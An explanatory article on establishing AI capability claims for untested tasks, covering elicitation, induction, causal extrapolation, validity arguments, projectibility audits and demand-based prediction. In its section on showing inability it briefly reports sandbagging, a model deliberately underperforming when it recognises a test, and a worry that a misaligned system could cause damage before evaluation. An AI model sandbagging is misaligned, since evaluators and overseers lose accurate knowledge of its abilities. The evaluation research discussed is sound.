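# Establishing Capability Claims for Domains Where an AI System Has Never Been Tested

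## What it means to claim an ability that has not been tested

A capability claim is a statement about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can or cannot do, such as that it can translate a contract or that it cannot break into a bank's network. Developers, customers and regulators rely on these claims, most of which are based on tests. A tester gives the system a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers, and reports the score. Other claims concern a task that nobody has watched the system attempt, perhaps because the attempt would be dangerous or take months, or because the system does not exist yet. Anyone making such a claim has to extrapolate, inferring how the system would do on that task (the target task) from results on other tasks that people can test (proxy tasks).

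Suppose a developer tests a language model on written chemistry questions and on software tasks that take a skilled programmer a day, and the model does well on both. The developer then says that the model can run a three-month materials-discovery project alone, although nobody has tested it on one. The model would have to choose candidate compounds, order experiments, read the results, change the plan when they are poor, and produce a new material that works. The test results are consistent with the developer's prediction, but they are equally consistent with a model that starts sensibly and loses track of the project in the third week.

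### Ability, performance and tendency

A system's capability is what it would achieve on a stated class of tasks, under stated conditions, if someone directed it to try. No tester will ever see most of the tasks in that class. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines a capability mathematically over a family of tasks, so skill at addition covers every pair of numbers, though any test can include only finitely many of them.

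A score is evidence of capability and no more than that. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that anyone who reads a score as a measurement has already assumed a theory of what being capable consists in. Most AI evaluations silently assume classical test theory, in which an observed score φ is a true score θ plus an error ε that averages out to zero:

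φ = θ + ε

With enough questions the errors cancel. Jo and Wilson object that the errors of language models do not behave this way. The phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding instructions all shift the results systematically, so a more realistic equation has a term for each:

φ = θ + s(phrasing) + r(settings) + g(context) + ε

A thousand more questions in the same format shrink the effect of ε and leave the other three terms where they were.

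Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate the difference between ability and performance with Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin does badly in a dim room but still has the ability. A language model can likewise do badly on a task it is able to do because of the prompt or the sampling settings. Good performance is also possible without the ability. Kevin might sort every vase correctly because he has already seen these vases with their labels, or because the forgeries in this batch happen to be in worse condition. Similarly, GPT-4, on the evidence Harding and Sharadin cite, had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect problems. BERT, an earlier language model, scored well on tests of logical inference mostly through shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises.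 Its results fell when researchers built examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

Capability also differs from propensity, which is what a system tends to do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) describe a system that could assign staff to jobs optimally but assigns them badly because it has a gender or age bias. In their formal model, more capability never lowers the chance of success, whereas a propensity has a best range. For example, too little risk aversion makes a system reckless, and too much paralyses it. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) offers a small demonstration of the difference between capability and propensity. Three language models supplied solutions outside ordinary cause and effect in 80 to 87% of trials when explicitly asked for them, which showed that they could write such solutions whatever they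 wrote by default. That check had only 90 trials and was not preregistered, so the percentages are rough. In the materials project, a model might have all the chemistry it needs and still fail because it stops every morning to ask for permission.

### What "trying" means for a model

The definition of capability contains the word "try", and a language model has no obvious will to try with. Harding and Sharadin address this with a conditional analysis, which philosophers have long used for human abilities: people can do something if they would do it on trying. In their version, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions (a prompt, sampling settings and so on) under which, across the relevant queries, its output reliably succeeds at X whenever an attempt at X is the best explanation of that output.

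Trying in this sense depends on how the output varies with the input and requires no inner life. A tester can check it by changing the input. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and otherwise stay the same. If a model answers 57 to the question "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay at 57 when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question fails the first check, and a model that picks a random number between 50 and 60 will usually fail the second. The tester discards the outputs that do not count as attempts and measures how reliably the model succeeds on the rest.

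This lets us separate refusal from inability. Developers commonly tune a model towards answers that people prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that such tuning makes a model attempt harmful tasks less often, but leaves its success rate mostly unchanged when it does attempt them. That would explain why a clever prompt or a little further training can bring the behaviour back.

Harding and Sharadin name several weaknesses in the account. In translation, almost any change of wording matters to the task, so the second check can't be applied. If a model attempts only a narrow slice of the queries, discarding the rest leaves little evidence. And a model that would never attempt a task under any prompt might still count as able to do it, which seems wrong; they suggest an amendment for that case. The materials project adds a practical obstacle, because nobody will run three months of laboratory work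 twice to see whether a different melting point leads to a different plan. An evaluator can still check single decisions. The model should change its next experiment when given a measurement that undermines its current plan, but keep the plan when given the old measurement in different units.

### The parts of a claim

The claim "The model can do materials discovery" is too vague to be right or wrong. A complete claim specifies the system, the class of tasks, the conditions, the standard of success and the success rate.

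| Part of the claim | In the materials example |
|---|---|
| System | A named version of the model, with its scaffold, literature search, simulation software and a link to a robotic laboratory |
| Class of tasks | Projects that take an experienced materials chemist about three months and aim at a new solid with a stated property |
| Conditions | A fixed budget for computing and experiments; no human advice after the first day |
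| Standard of success | A second laboratory makes the material and confirms the property |
| Success rate | At least half of such projects |

The first row needs the most care. One model may exist in many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, as the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice notes. For long tasks, developers also surround the model with a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps. Harding and Sharadin count the scaffold among the background conditions until it grows so complex that it amounts to a new model. For a claim about a laboratory project, it is simpler to treat the model and scaffold as one system and name both. The conditions matter because outside help can change what the claim is about. If a chemist gives advice every Friday, the claim is about what a chemist can do with the system.

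Published papers often omit these parts. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among the papers whose full text could be retrieved, 18.4% gave the date of testing. Of those on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. They give the hypothetical example of a clinical study that tests a small model without reasoning, tools or web search, and that newspapers report as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis".

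A capability claim that doesn't specify a success rate may be impossible to establish. Wu and colleagues show that a tester can estimate average performance over a stated distribution of tasks by random sampling, whatever goes on inside the model. A claim that the model is correct in every case is harder to establish, because all the errors may be among the cases nobody tried. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs and the model errs on M of them, in general a tester who makes far fewer than 2ⁿ/M queries cannot reliably tell it from a perfect model. With n = 30 and a thousand errors, that is about a million queries. The relevant success rate also depends on the use. A laboratory might want the system to succeed in half its projects before buying it, while for some harmful abilities, success in a single situation may be cause for concern.

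Compared against the table, the developer's two tests fall short in different ways. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that testers say it measures. The chemistry questions may measure chemical knowledge well, but they measure research ability poorly because none requires a decision about what to try next. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions in which testers obtained it. If the software tasks came with clear instructions and instant automatic marking, success on them may not predict success in a laboratory where a furnace drifts and results arrive in the third month. The first fault is common because automated marking pulls test designers towards whatever a machine can easily score, as NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators,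 warns.

### Why there may be no test

A target task may be permanently off limits to testers because it is dangerous or illegal. For example, testers should not have a model guide the making of a new pathogen to find out whether it can. Harding and Sharadin list this ability among those that no fixed benchmark seems to suit. Testers can run milder proxy tasks instead.

Length and cost can delay a test, but they don't make it impossible. In the materials project, for example, twenty trial projects would occupy twenty laboratories for three months, or one laboratory for five years, and someone could pay for that. However, the leading developers release new models every few weeks or months, as Gringras and Salahshoor observe, so few people may still be using the tested system by the time the trials end.

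Some tasks come up too rarely for a system to be tested on them repeatedly. Engineers who want to know whether a system could restart a national power grid after a total blackout can rehearse in simulation, but they can only test it on the real task when a blackout happens, and that gives them a single result.

A task may also be new, with no human record to compare against and no marking scheme. Harding and Sharadin put scientific and mathematical discovery in this group, since most people cannot do it and it remains poorly understood. Such a task can be tested once someone defines success, which is often easier than doing the task. For example, a laboratory can measure whether a solid conducts electricity without knowing beforehand which solid will.

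A system may also be untested because it does not exist yet. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, stress that evaluators can interact with an existing model but must infer the abilities of a future one from its predecessors. Evaluators can test the future model once the developer has trained it, which is soon enough for most purposes. But Barnett and Thiergart worry that a powerful system that acts against its developers' intentions could do damage during training or internal use, before evaluators test it.

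These differences affect how far to trust whoever makes the claim. A claim about an ability that will eventually be tested is a forecast, and someone who makes several such claims builds a track record. But if the test is too dangerous to run, no record on the target task can build up, and the claim will always depend on indirect evidence.

### Why "cannot" is harder to show than "can"

Harding and Sharadin's definition begins with "there exists some set of background conditions". An evaluator can show that a statement of this form is true by finding one set of conditions that works, but can show that it is false only by ruling out every set.

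If the model completes the materials project once, without hidden human help or an answer copied from its training data, then it can complete such a project. One success doesn't establish its success rate. A model that succeeds on only one project in five would still have a 20% chance of passing a single trial.

A failure is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in the elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and effort that evaluators use to get a system's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from early work on hacking ability. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of software flaw. Project Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, where it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it had several attempts. Anyone who had taken the 5% as a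 ceiling would have been wrong by a factor of twenty. A model might also underperform on purpose when it recognises a test, which is known as sandbagging. Fine-tuning may counter this where people can supply examples of the right answer, but Barnett and Thiergart see no such remedy for abilities beyond the human level.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's own evaluation as a lower bound, because outsiders with a better scaffold or more computing power can exceed it. It recommends that developers publish the result as a lower bound, along with the elicitation methods they used. NAAIMES warns of the opposite error, overfitting, where evaluators tune the prompts so closely to the test that the score overstates what the system would do elsewhere.

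Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. This is logically right but too strong as a guide to belief, as their own treatment of misuse shows. To learn what attackers could do with a model, evaluators need only be better than the attackers at drawing out its abilities, and access to fine-tuning or to a version without safety training can give them that advantage. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard, and a leak of the model would put attackers on nearly the same footing as evaluators. Still, failures can support the claim that nobody with a given budget, access and skill could get the system to do X. An inability argument reasons from failure at proxy tasks to the absence of a harmful ability, and a good one has to limit its claim in this way.

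In the materials case, a week of failures with a borrowed scaffold would be weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. But if three experienced teams, free to fine-tune the model and build their own scaffolds, all failed to get it through the first month, an ordinary laboratory would have good reason to believe that it could not get the model through all three months.

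## When a result may be extended to unseen tasks

Extending a result to an untested task is induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Philosophers disagree about what makes an induction sound. A justified extension is called projectible, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

### Goodman's riddle

Suppose a gemologist has examined many emeralds before some time t, and every one was green. This seems to support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald the gemologist examined is therefore grue as well as green, so the observations fit the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue equally well. But for an emerald first examined after t, one hypothesis predicts green and the other predicts blue. Examining more emeralds before t would not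 help decide between the hypotheses, because each green emerald would fit both.

The form of the words "green" and "grue" does not show which one to use for predictions. "Grue" has a date in its definition, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that this depends on which words a speaker starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t and otherwise green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and otherwise bleen, so for them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition.

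Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the counterpart in AI testing. A model scores well on a legal benchmark in which each question comes with the text needed to answer it. Its scores fit three descriptions of what it is doing: "general legal reasoning", "answering questions on supplied text" and "recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources". These descriptions predict different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires the model to find the current law, compare sources and cite them. A thousand more questions with supplied text would not rule out any of the three, just as a thousand more emeralds before t would not help the gemologist. A tester can do better than the gemologist by choosing cases for which the descriptions predict different results, for example by taking the supplied text away. But if the target task cannot be tested,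 neither can some of the cases that would distinguish the descriptions.

Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. People have used "green" in far more past predictions than "grue", and when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, he favors the one with the better entrenched words. This is a fair account of how people choose, but it gives no reason to expect their choices to match how nature works. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, adds that facts about entrenchment are no easier to discover than facts about which classes matter in nature, so Goodman may have replaced one hard question with another.

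Entrenchment is an especially weak guide for AI, because words like "reasoning" became entrenched through their use in predicting what people do. Reynolds cites a study by Jung and colleagues, who gave language models questionnaires designed for humans. The scores correlated with one another much as psychological theory predicts. But on sexism and racism, the models' ranking by questionnaire score was the opposite of their ranking by behaviour on matched tasks. The study measured attitudes, not capabilities, but it shows that a category long used for humans can mislead when applied to models.

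### Local facts

Norton (2003) argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* that whether a result may be extended depends on facts about the subject matter. He compares two inferences: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. They have the same form, but only the first is safe. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties, whereas "wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton calls the fact that supports an induction its material postulate. No such fact holds everywhere, so he concludes that "all induction is local". Even the rule about elements has exceptions, since sulphur comes in several forms with different melting points.

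On this view, a result from one copy of a model carries over to another copy with the same settings, as it would between samples of bismuth, because both copies perform the same computation. The category "chemistry tasks" looks more like "wax", because the activities it covers may have little in common.

Critics have asked how anyone comes to know the local facts. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, which defends Norton, credits the philosopher Thomas Kelly with finding the natural objection to the theory, which is that some inductions seem reasonable even though the person making them knows no relevant local facts. The theory also faces a threat of regress, because people presumably learned the local facts by earlier inductions, which needed local facts of their own. In a later book, Norton replies that the regress arises only for those who try to justify induction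 by universal rules, and that if he is wrong about this, his theory is no worse off than its rivals. An evaluator can live with the regress, as chemists do, but has the practical difficulty of not knowing the relevant local facts. Chemists know what makes two samples of bismuth alike, while there is much less agreement on what makes two tasks alike for a language model.

### Shared mechanisms and the extrapolator's circle

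Biologists face a similar problem when they test a chemical on animals to learn what it does to people. The philosopher Daniel Steel gives the example of aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds, in *Across the Boundaries*, and Trott retells it in a review of the book, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer, though many also had hepatitis B, which causes it too. Feeding people the poison to find out would have been unethical, so researchers compared how the three species process it. Mice are very good at neutralising the poison in the second phase of their metabolism, and rats and humans are not, so the rat is the better guide to humans.

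In what Steel calls comparative process tracing, researchers work out the steps from cause to effect in an animal, then compare it with humans at the steps where a difference is likely and would matter. A late step through which the whole effect has to pass is especially informative, because any important difference earlier in the chain should show up there. The alternative is to assume that the two populations are alike. Drawing on Steel and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) calls this extrapolation based on hope.

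Steel also named the main objection the extrapolator's circle. Suppose X causes Z and Z causes Y in the population that researchers can study. To show that the same mechanism operates in the target population, they would have to show that X causes Z and Z causes Y there too. But then they would already know that X causes Y in the target, and would not need the original study. Steel answers that comparing a few well-chosen steps takes less knowledge than establishing the whole mechanism in the target.

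Khosrowi doubts that this works where the cause has not yet acted in the target population. People had already eaten aflatoxins and developed cancer, so researchers had human data to interpret. A government that wants to know whether free bed nets will reduce malaria in a new region has no such data. People in some places have used the nets for fishing, and statistics from a region without nets can't show whether its residents would do the same. Khosrowi suggests studying parts of the mechanism without running the programme. Researchers can test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents what they would do with a free net. The answers may be unreliable, but they are better than simply hoping that people will use the nets as intended.

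An untested AI task is like the region without nets. Evaluators can try the system on parts of the task, or ask specialists where such work usually goes wrong, as long as they remember that the parts may behave differently when combined. They may also not need to understand the mechanism. Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021) argue in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation* that evidence of mechanisms is not indispensable.

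### Formal conditions

The literature on external validity mostly lists threats, or ways that applying a result elsewhere can go wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, remark that "threats are safer to cite than assumptions", because listing threats makes a researcher look prudent without inviting the criticism that a stated assumption would. They set out to state the assumptions under which researchers can legitimately apply a causal effect from an experiment to a population they can only observe.

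Their tool is the selection diagram, in which arrows run between variables from cause to effect and a marker S appears wherever the two populations may differ. Leaving out a marker is a substantive claim that the mechanism at that point is the same in both populations. A set of rules called the do-calculus then determines whether the effect in the target follows from the experiment together with observations of the target.

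*The Do-Calculus Revisited (2012)* gives three simple cases, one of them a pair of populations that differ only in age. Write do(x) for giving everyone treatment x, y for the outcome, z for age, P for probabilities in the experiment and P\* for those in the target. Then

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

The formula weights the result for each age group in the experiment by that group's share of the target population. If a treatment cures 60% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, it cures 40% in a trial with equal numbers of each. For a town where three-quarters of the patients are older, the formula predicts 30%.

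The calculation depends on the diagram being correct, and Pearl and Bareinboim say that the diagram's causal assumptions cannot come from non-experimental data alone. The formula assumes that age changes the treatment's effect in the same way in both places. Khosrowi describes how such an assumption can fail, since extra lessons might help pupils in one school system but harm them in another where classmates look down on those who attend. In another of the three cases, the populations differ in how an intermediate variable responds to the treatment. The formula for that case needs data on this response in the target population, which do not exist if nobody there has had the treatment. For a wholly untested task, the method is more useful for identifying which assumption an extension depends on than for producing a number.

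### Validity as an argument

Educational testers have long had to defend such assumptions, because an exam result is of little interest unless it helps predict what the candidate will do later. The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats validity as a property of a proposed interpretation or use of a score, not of the test itself. In his approach, whoever uses the score first states the inferences that lead from it to the conclusion, and the assumptions behind each inference. Kane calls this the interpretation/use argument. They then evaluate the evidence for those assumptions in a validity argument.

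Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this to machine learning. If M is the measured result, A the assumptions and I the inference, then

M ∧ A → I

so the measurement and the assumptions together imply the conclusion. Researchers state the inference, list the conditions it requires, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

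Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which the reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. When researchers rebuilt the test set by the original procedure, the models did about 11 to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Scores also dropped sharply on other image collections, while rankings remained stable. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept that a model that ranks higher on ImageNet tends to rank higher elsewhere, but advise caution in assuming that its error rate will carry over. Capability claims usually state that a system will succeed, not merely that it will do better than its predecessor, so stable rankings give them only limited support.

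### When justified steps do not form a chain

Most arguments from a benchmark to a practical conclusion have several steps, and often different people supply the evidence for each. Kane observed that such a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Reynolds raises a prior question, which is whether the links form a chain at all. Let C₁ and C₂ be two inferences, let Warr(C) mean that the evidence for C is good enough for the purpose, and let C₂∘C₁ be the inference that makes first C₁ and then C₂. Then

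Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂∘C₁)

In words, good evidence for each of two steps does not by itself amount to good evidence for taking one after the other. Reynolds concedes that Kane's framework already has room for this point. What Reynolds adds is a procedure, the projectibility audit, which compares the end of each step with the start of the next in five fields. In a legal example, the fields look like this:

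| Field | Benchmark | Use in a law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A named version of the model | The model with a legal database, search settings, instructions and review by a lawyer |
| Population of cases | Further questions written to the same templates | Research requests of two stated kinds |
| Conditions | Fixed prompts and a fixed scorer | The firm's own database and review rules |
| Outcome | A correct answer | A serious defect left in the final memo |
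| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

People might describe both columns as "the model doing legal tasks", but the columns differ in every field. Extending a result from one to the other requires separate evidence, for each difference, that the result still holds.

Reynolds shows what happens without a bridge. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions on supplied text correctly, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that searches for its own sources. These findings don't establish that the reviewed memos are nearly always right, because the application could also miss a decisive case on 20% of requests and leave no sign of it in the draft. One memo in five would then have a serious defect, even though both findings were true. Sellers of commercial legal-research tools drew a similar unsupported inference when they advertised their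 products as free of invented material because the products searched a trusted database.

Two steps can also meet in all five fields and still fail to combine. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of its draft and Z the state of the memo after review. The chance of each final result, given the score, is

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

One study may estimate how drafts vary with the score, and another how review changes drafts on average. The second study gives P(Z | D), but the formula requires P(Z | D, B). The two are interchangeable if, once the state of the draft is known, the score doesn't help predict the result of review. They are not if the best-scoring systems mostly omit cases, which reviewers overlook, while the worst invent citations, which reviewers catch. An average catch rate of 90% would then be too high for the best-scoring systems. So the assumptions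 behind the two steps have to be compatible. The conclusion also has to reflect the uncertainty in both steps and any overlap in their evidence, since twenty outputs from one model can't be counted as tests of twenty models.

### A worked case

Reynolds works through the audit with invented data. An employment-law group in Ontario wants to use an AI application to draft research memos. The group allows two kinds of request, one about whether a termination clause is enforceable and one about how much notice of dismissal is reasonable. It sets aside 200 past requests of each kind, and lawyers list the controlling authorities for each request before the application produces anything.

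The application drafts two memos per request, one under ordinary conditions and one after testers plant similar but irrelevant cases near the top of its search results. Lawyers review every draft, and other lawyers then look for serious defects: a citation that can't be traced to a source, a cited passage that doesn't support the point, or a missing authority.

The firm will tolerate defects in 3% of final memos, and it sets the rule for judging the results in advance. The claim that the workflow meets this standard is supported if the upper 95% confidence bound on the defect rate is below 3% and every citation in the final memos can be traced to a source. The claim fails if the lower bound is above 3% or if any untraceable citation remains. Any other result leaves it unresolved. The bounds account for random variation in a sample of 200.

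| Request and condition | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | Bound on the final rate | Citations that lead nowhere | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
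| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

The difference between one defect and two is small, and an "unresolved" result is not a failure. The observed rate of 1% is well within the firm's tolerance, but 200 memos are too few to rule out a true rate slightly above 3%. The firm can narrow the interval by collecting more cases with irrelevant material added. Pooling these results with the ordinary ones wouldn't work, because the combined rate would not be specific to memos with irrelevant material.

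The two kinds of request also need separate tests. Review reduced defective memos by 97% for termination clauses but by only 65% for reasonable notice, although both are employment law and the same review rules applied. A firm that measured review only on termination clauses and assumed the same benefit for notice periods would badly underestimate its errors.

The study supports a claim only about termination-clause requests that meet the written criteria and are handled by the same version of the application under the same review. Whether the claim holds for a later version is unresolved because nobody has tested one. The study also doesn't establish whether the developer's benchmark score predicts defects in legal memos, because the firm tested only one system and would need several to see whether better scores go with fewer defects. Reynolds calls this relation "replacement", meaning that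 direct evidence from the firm's own work replaces the argument from the benchmark without confirming it.

The audit has limits, most of which Reynolds acknowledges. Someone has to think of the differences that might matter, and may miss one. An evaluator can keep narrowing a failed claim until it passes, so the claim and the rule should be fixed beforehand. Nobody has yet compared decisions made with and without the audit. The law firm's case was also easier because the firm could sample its own target task. When a task is too dangerous to attempt, replacement is not possible, and the evaluator has to build the chain step by step.

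### The audit applied to the materials project

In the materials example, the developer's chemistry and software tests differ from the three-month project in every field. The object changes from a model answering questions to a model with a scaffold and a robotic laboratory, the cases change from questions and programs to research projects, and the outcome changes from a correct answer to a material that a second laboratory can reproduce. The conditions and the period differ too. The two tests also cannot be combined into a chain of inference, because neither result supplies a premise for the other. The claim is unresolved rather than defeated, because no one has seen the system fail at anything like the project.

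The developer could get some of the missing evidence from records of finished projects. Evaluators would show the model the state of a project after two months, ask it for the next experiment, and have chemists compare its choice with those of experienced researchers without knowing which was the model's. Good results would support a claim about single decisions in projects that people had run competently up to that point. They would not show that the model could run a whole project, because it would then have to work from a record that included its own earlier mistakes.

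Even if all the fields matched, multiplying two success rates could give the wrong answer. Suppose 60% of the compounds the model proposes would have the desired property if someone made them, and the robotic laboratory succeeds in making 70% of the compounds that chemists send it. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that 42% of the model's proposals will end in a working material. But chemists tend to propose compounds they know how to make, and the model's proposals may be harder to make. If the compounds that would have the desired property are also the hardest to synthesise, the true figure could be far lower, so the laboratory should first try to make a sample of the model's own proposals.

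## Predicting success from what a task demands

To extend a result from proxy tasks to a target task, an evaluator has to know what the tasks have in common, which a benchmark average doesn't show. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that scored 79.8% on problems from an American mathematics competition. That score doesn't show whether the model will solve a particular problem from the same competition, even one that is obviously among the easiest or hardest. It is even less useful for predicting performance on other kinds of mathematics, because it depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model.

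Evaluators could instead rate how much of each ability a task demands, estimate how much the system has, and compare the two. An engineer who knows a crane's load limit and a girder's weight can predict whether the crane will lift it, without knowing what share of past lifts succeeded. Evaluators can rate a task without anyone attempting it, so in principle they could rate one that is too dangerous or expensive to test.

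### Rating the tasks

Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), uses 18 rubrics, or written scoring guides. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, picking out relevant information and working out what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make a question harder without demanding more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have already appeared on the internet or in textbooks and tests. Volume rises with the time a competent person would need. For example, ten easy sums that earn credit only if all ten are right require no more arithmetic skill than one sum, but they give ten chances to make a mistake. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a blind guess fails, which is 75% for a question with four options.

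Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+, with three example questions per level. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people should be able to answer a question one level up, so that a 4 in logic is comparable to a 4 in chemistry. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 roughly follow schooling from elementary to graduate education. The levels are judgements, though, and some look doubtful. One classic puzzle asks where Sally will look for her marble after Anne moves it while Sally is away. Zhou and colleagues suggest this might rate 4 for understanding other minds, but most schoolchildren get it right.

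The researchers assembled 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and GPT-4o produced almost 290,000 ratings of them. Five co-authors also rated a sample by hand and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

### Estimating what a system can supply

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the whole set, from the old Babbage, which got 10% right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84%. To measure one ability, they sorted the questions by how much they demand of it and left out any question that demands more of something else. Success usually fell as the demand rose. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's results and took the model's ability to be the level of demand at which its chance of success is 50%.

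For example, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. It is slightly more likely than not to succeed at tasks that demand level 4, much more likely to succeed at level 2, and more likely to fail than succeed at level 5. A user who needs it to succeed nine times in ten would have to keep to tasks well below 4.3.

Unlike an average, this estimate does not depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama answered 62% of the natural-science questions correctly. If a tester copied the level 5 questions 500 times, Llama's average would drop below 40%, but the curve would not move and the ability would still be 4.3. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the institutions behind the work, notes that the same model can score above 90% on undemanding reasoning tests and below 15% on demanding ones.

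### Comparing supply with demand

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a system whose four abilities are at levels (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task whose demands are (0, 4, 1, 0).

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of the system | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Demand of the task | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Surplus or shortfall | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |
| Chance of success on this demand alone | 73% | 12% | 95% | 88% |

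The comparison both predicts and explains failure, because the system's second ability is two levels below what the task demands. To succeed, the system would need more of that ability, or the task would have to demand less of it.

This prediction assumes that the weakest ability decides the outcome. The last row of the table comes from a formula that Zhou and colleagues tested, in which a is the ability, d is the demand, and each chance is

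σ(a − d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

The formula then averages the chances, along with a term for guessing. Leaving guessing aside, the lowest of the four chances is 12%, their geometric mean is 52% and their ordinary mean is 67%. The same two profiles can therefore predict failure or success, depending on how far strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. The profiles alone don't show how far it does, and this probably differs between tasks.

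Zhou and colleagues got better predictions by training a program to combine the ratings. For each model, they trained a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees. It takes a question's 19 ratings and returns the probability that the model will answer correctly. The classifier learns directly from which questions the model got right and doesn't use the ability profile, so its accuracy only indirectly supports the simple comparison of a model's abilities with a question's demands.

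### How far the predictions reach

Two metrics measure how good such predictions are. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual success rate. If the classifier gives a set of tasks a 70% chance of success and 60% of them succeed, its error on those tasks is 0.10.

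Zhou and colleagues compared their classifier with two others that work from the question's text. One uses an average of numerical codes for the words, and the other is a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success. They tested all three on new questions from familiar tasks, then on whole tasks and finally whole benchmarks that were withheld from training. The table gives the AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to the stronger language models.

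| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word averages | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| Withheld tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| Withheld benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the ratings predict success no better than the fine-tuned Llama. Their advantage appears as the questions become less like the training data, which is the case that matters for an untested task. Even so, an average AUROC of 0.75 means that the classifier ranks a failure above a success about a quarter of the time. Between familiar tasks and withheld benchmarks, the AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1. The other reasoning models in the study show drops similar to o1's, and most leading models are now reasoning models.

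Some of the predictive power has little to do with ability. A classifier that uses only the ratings for atypicality, volume and unguessability scores 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on withheld benchmarks. One that uses only the other 16 ratings scores 0.83 and 0.73. The ability and knowledge ratings therefore account for most of the predictive power on new benchmarks.

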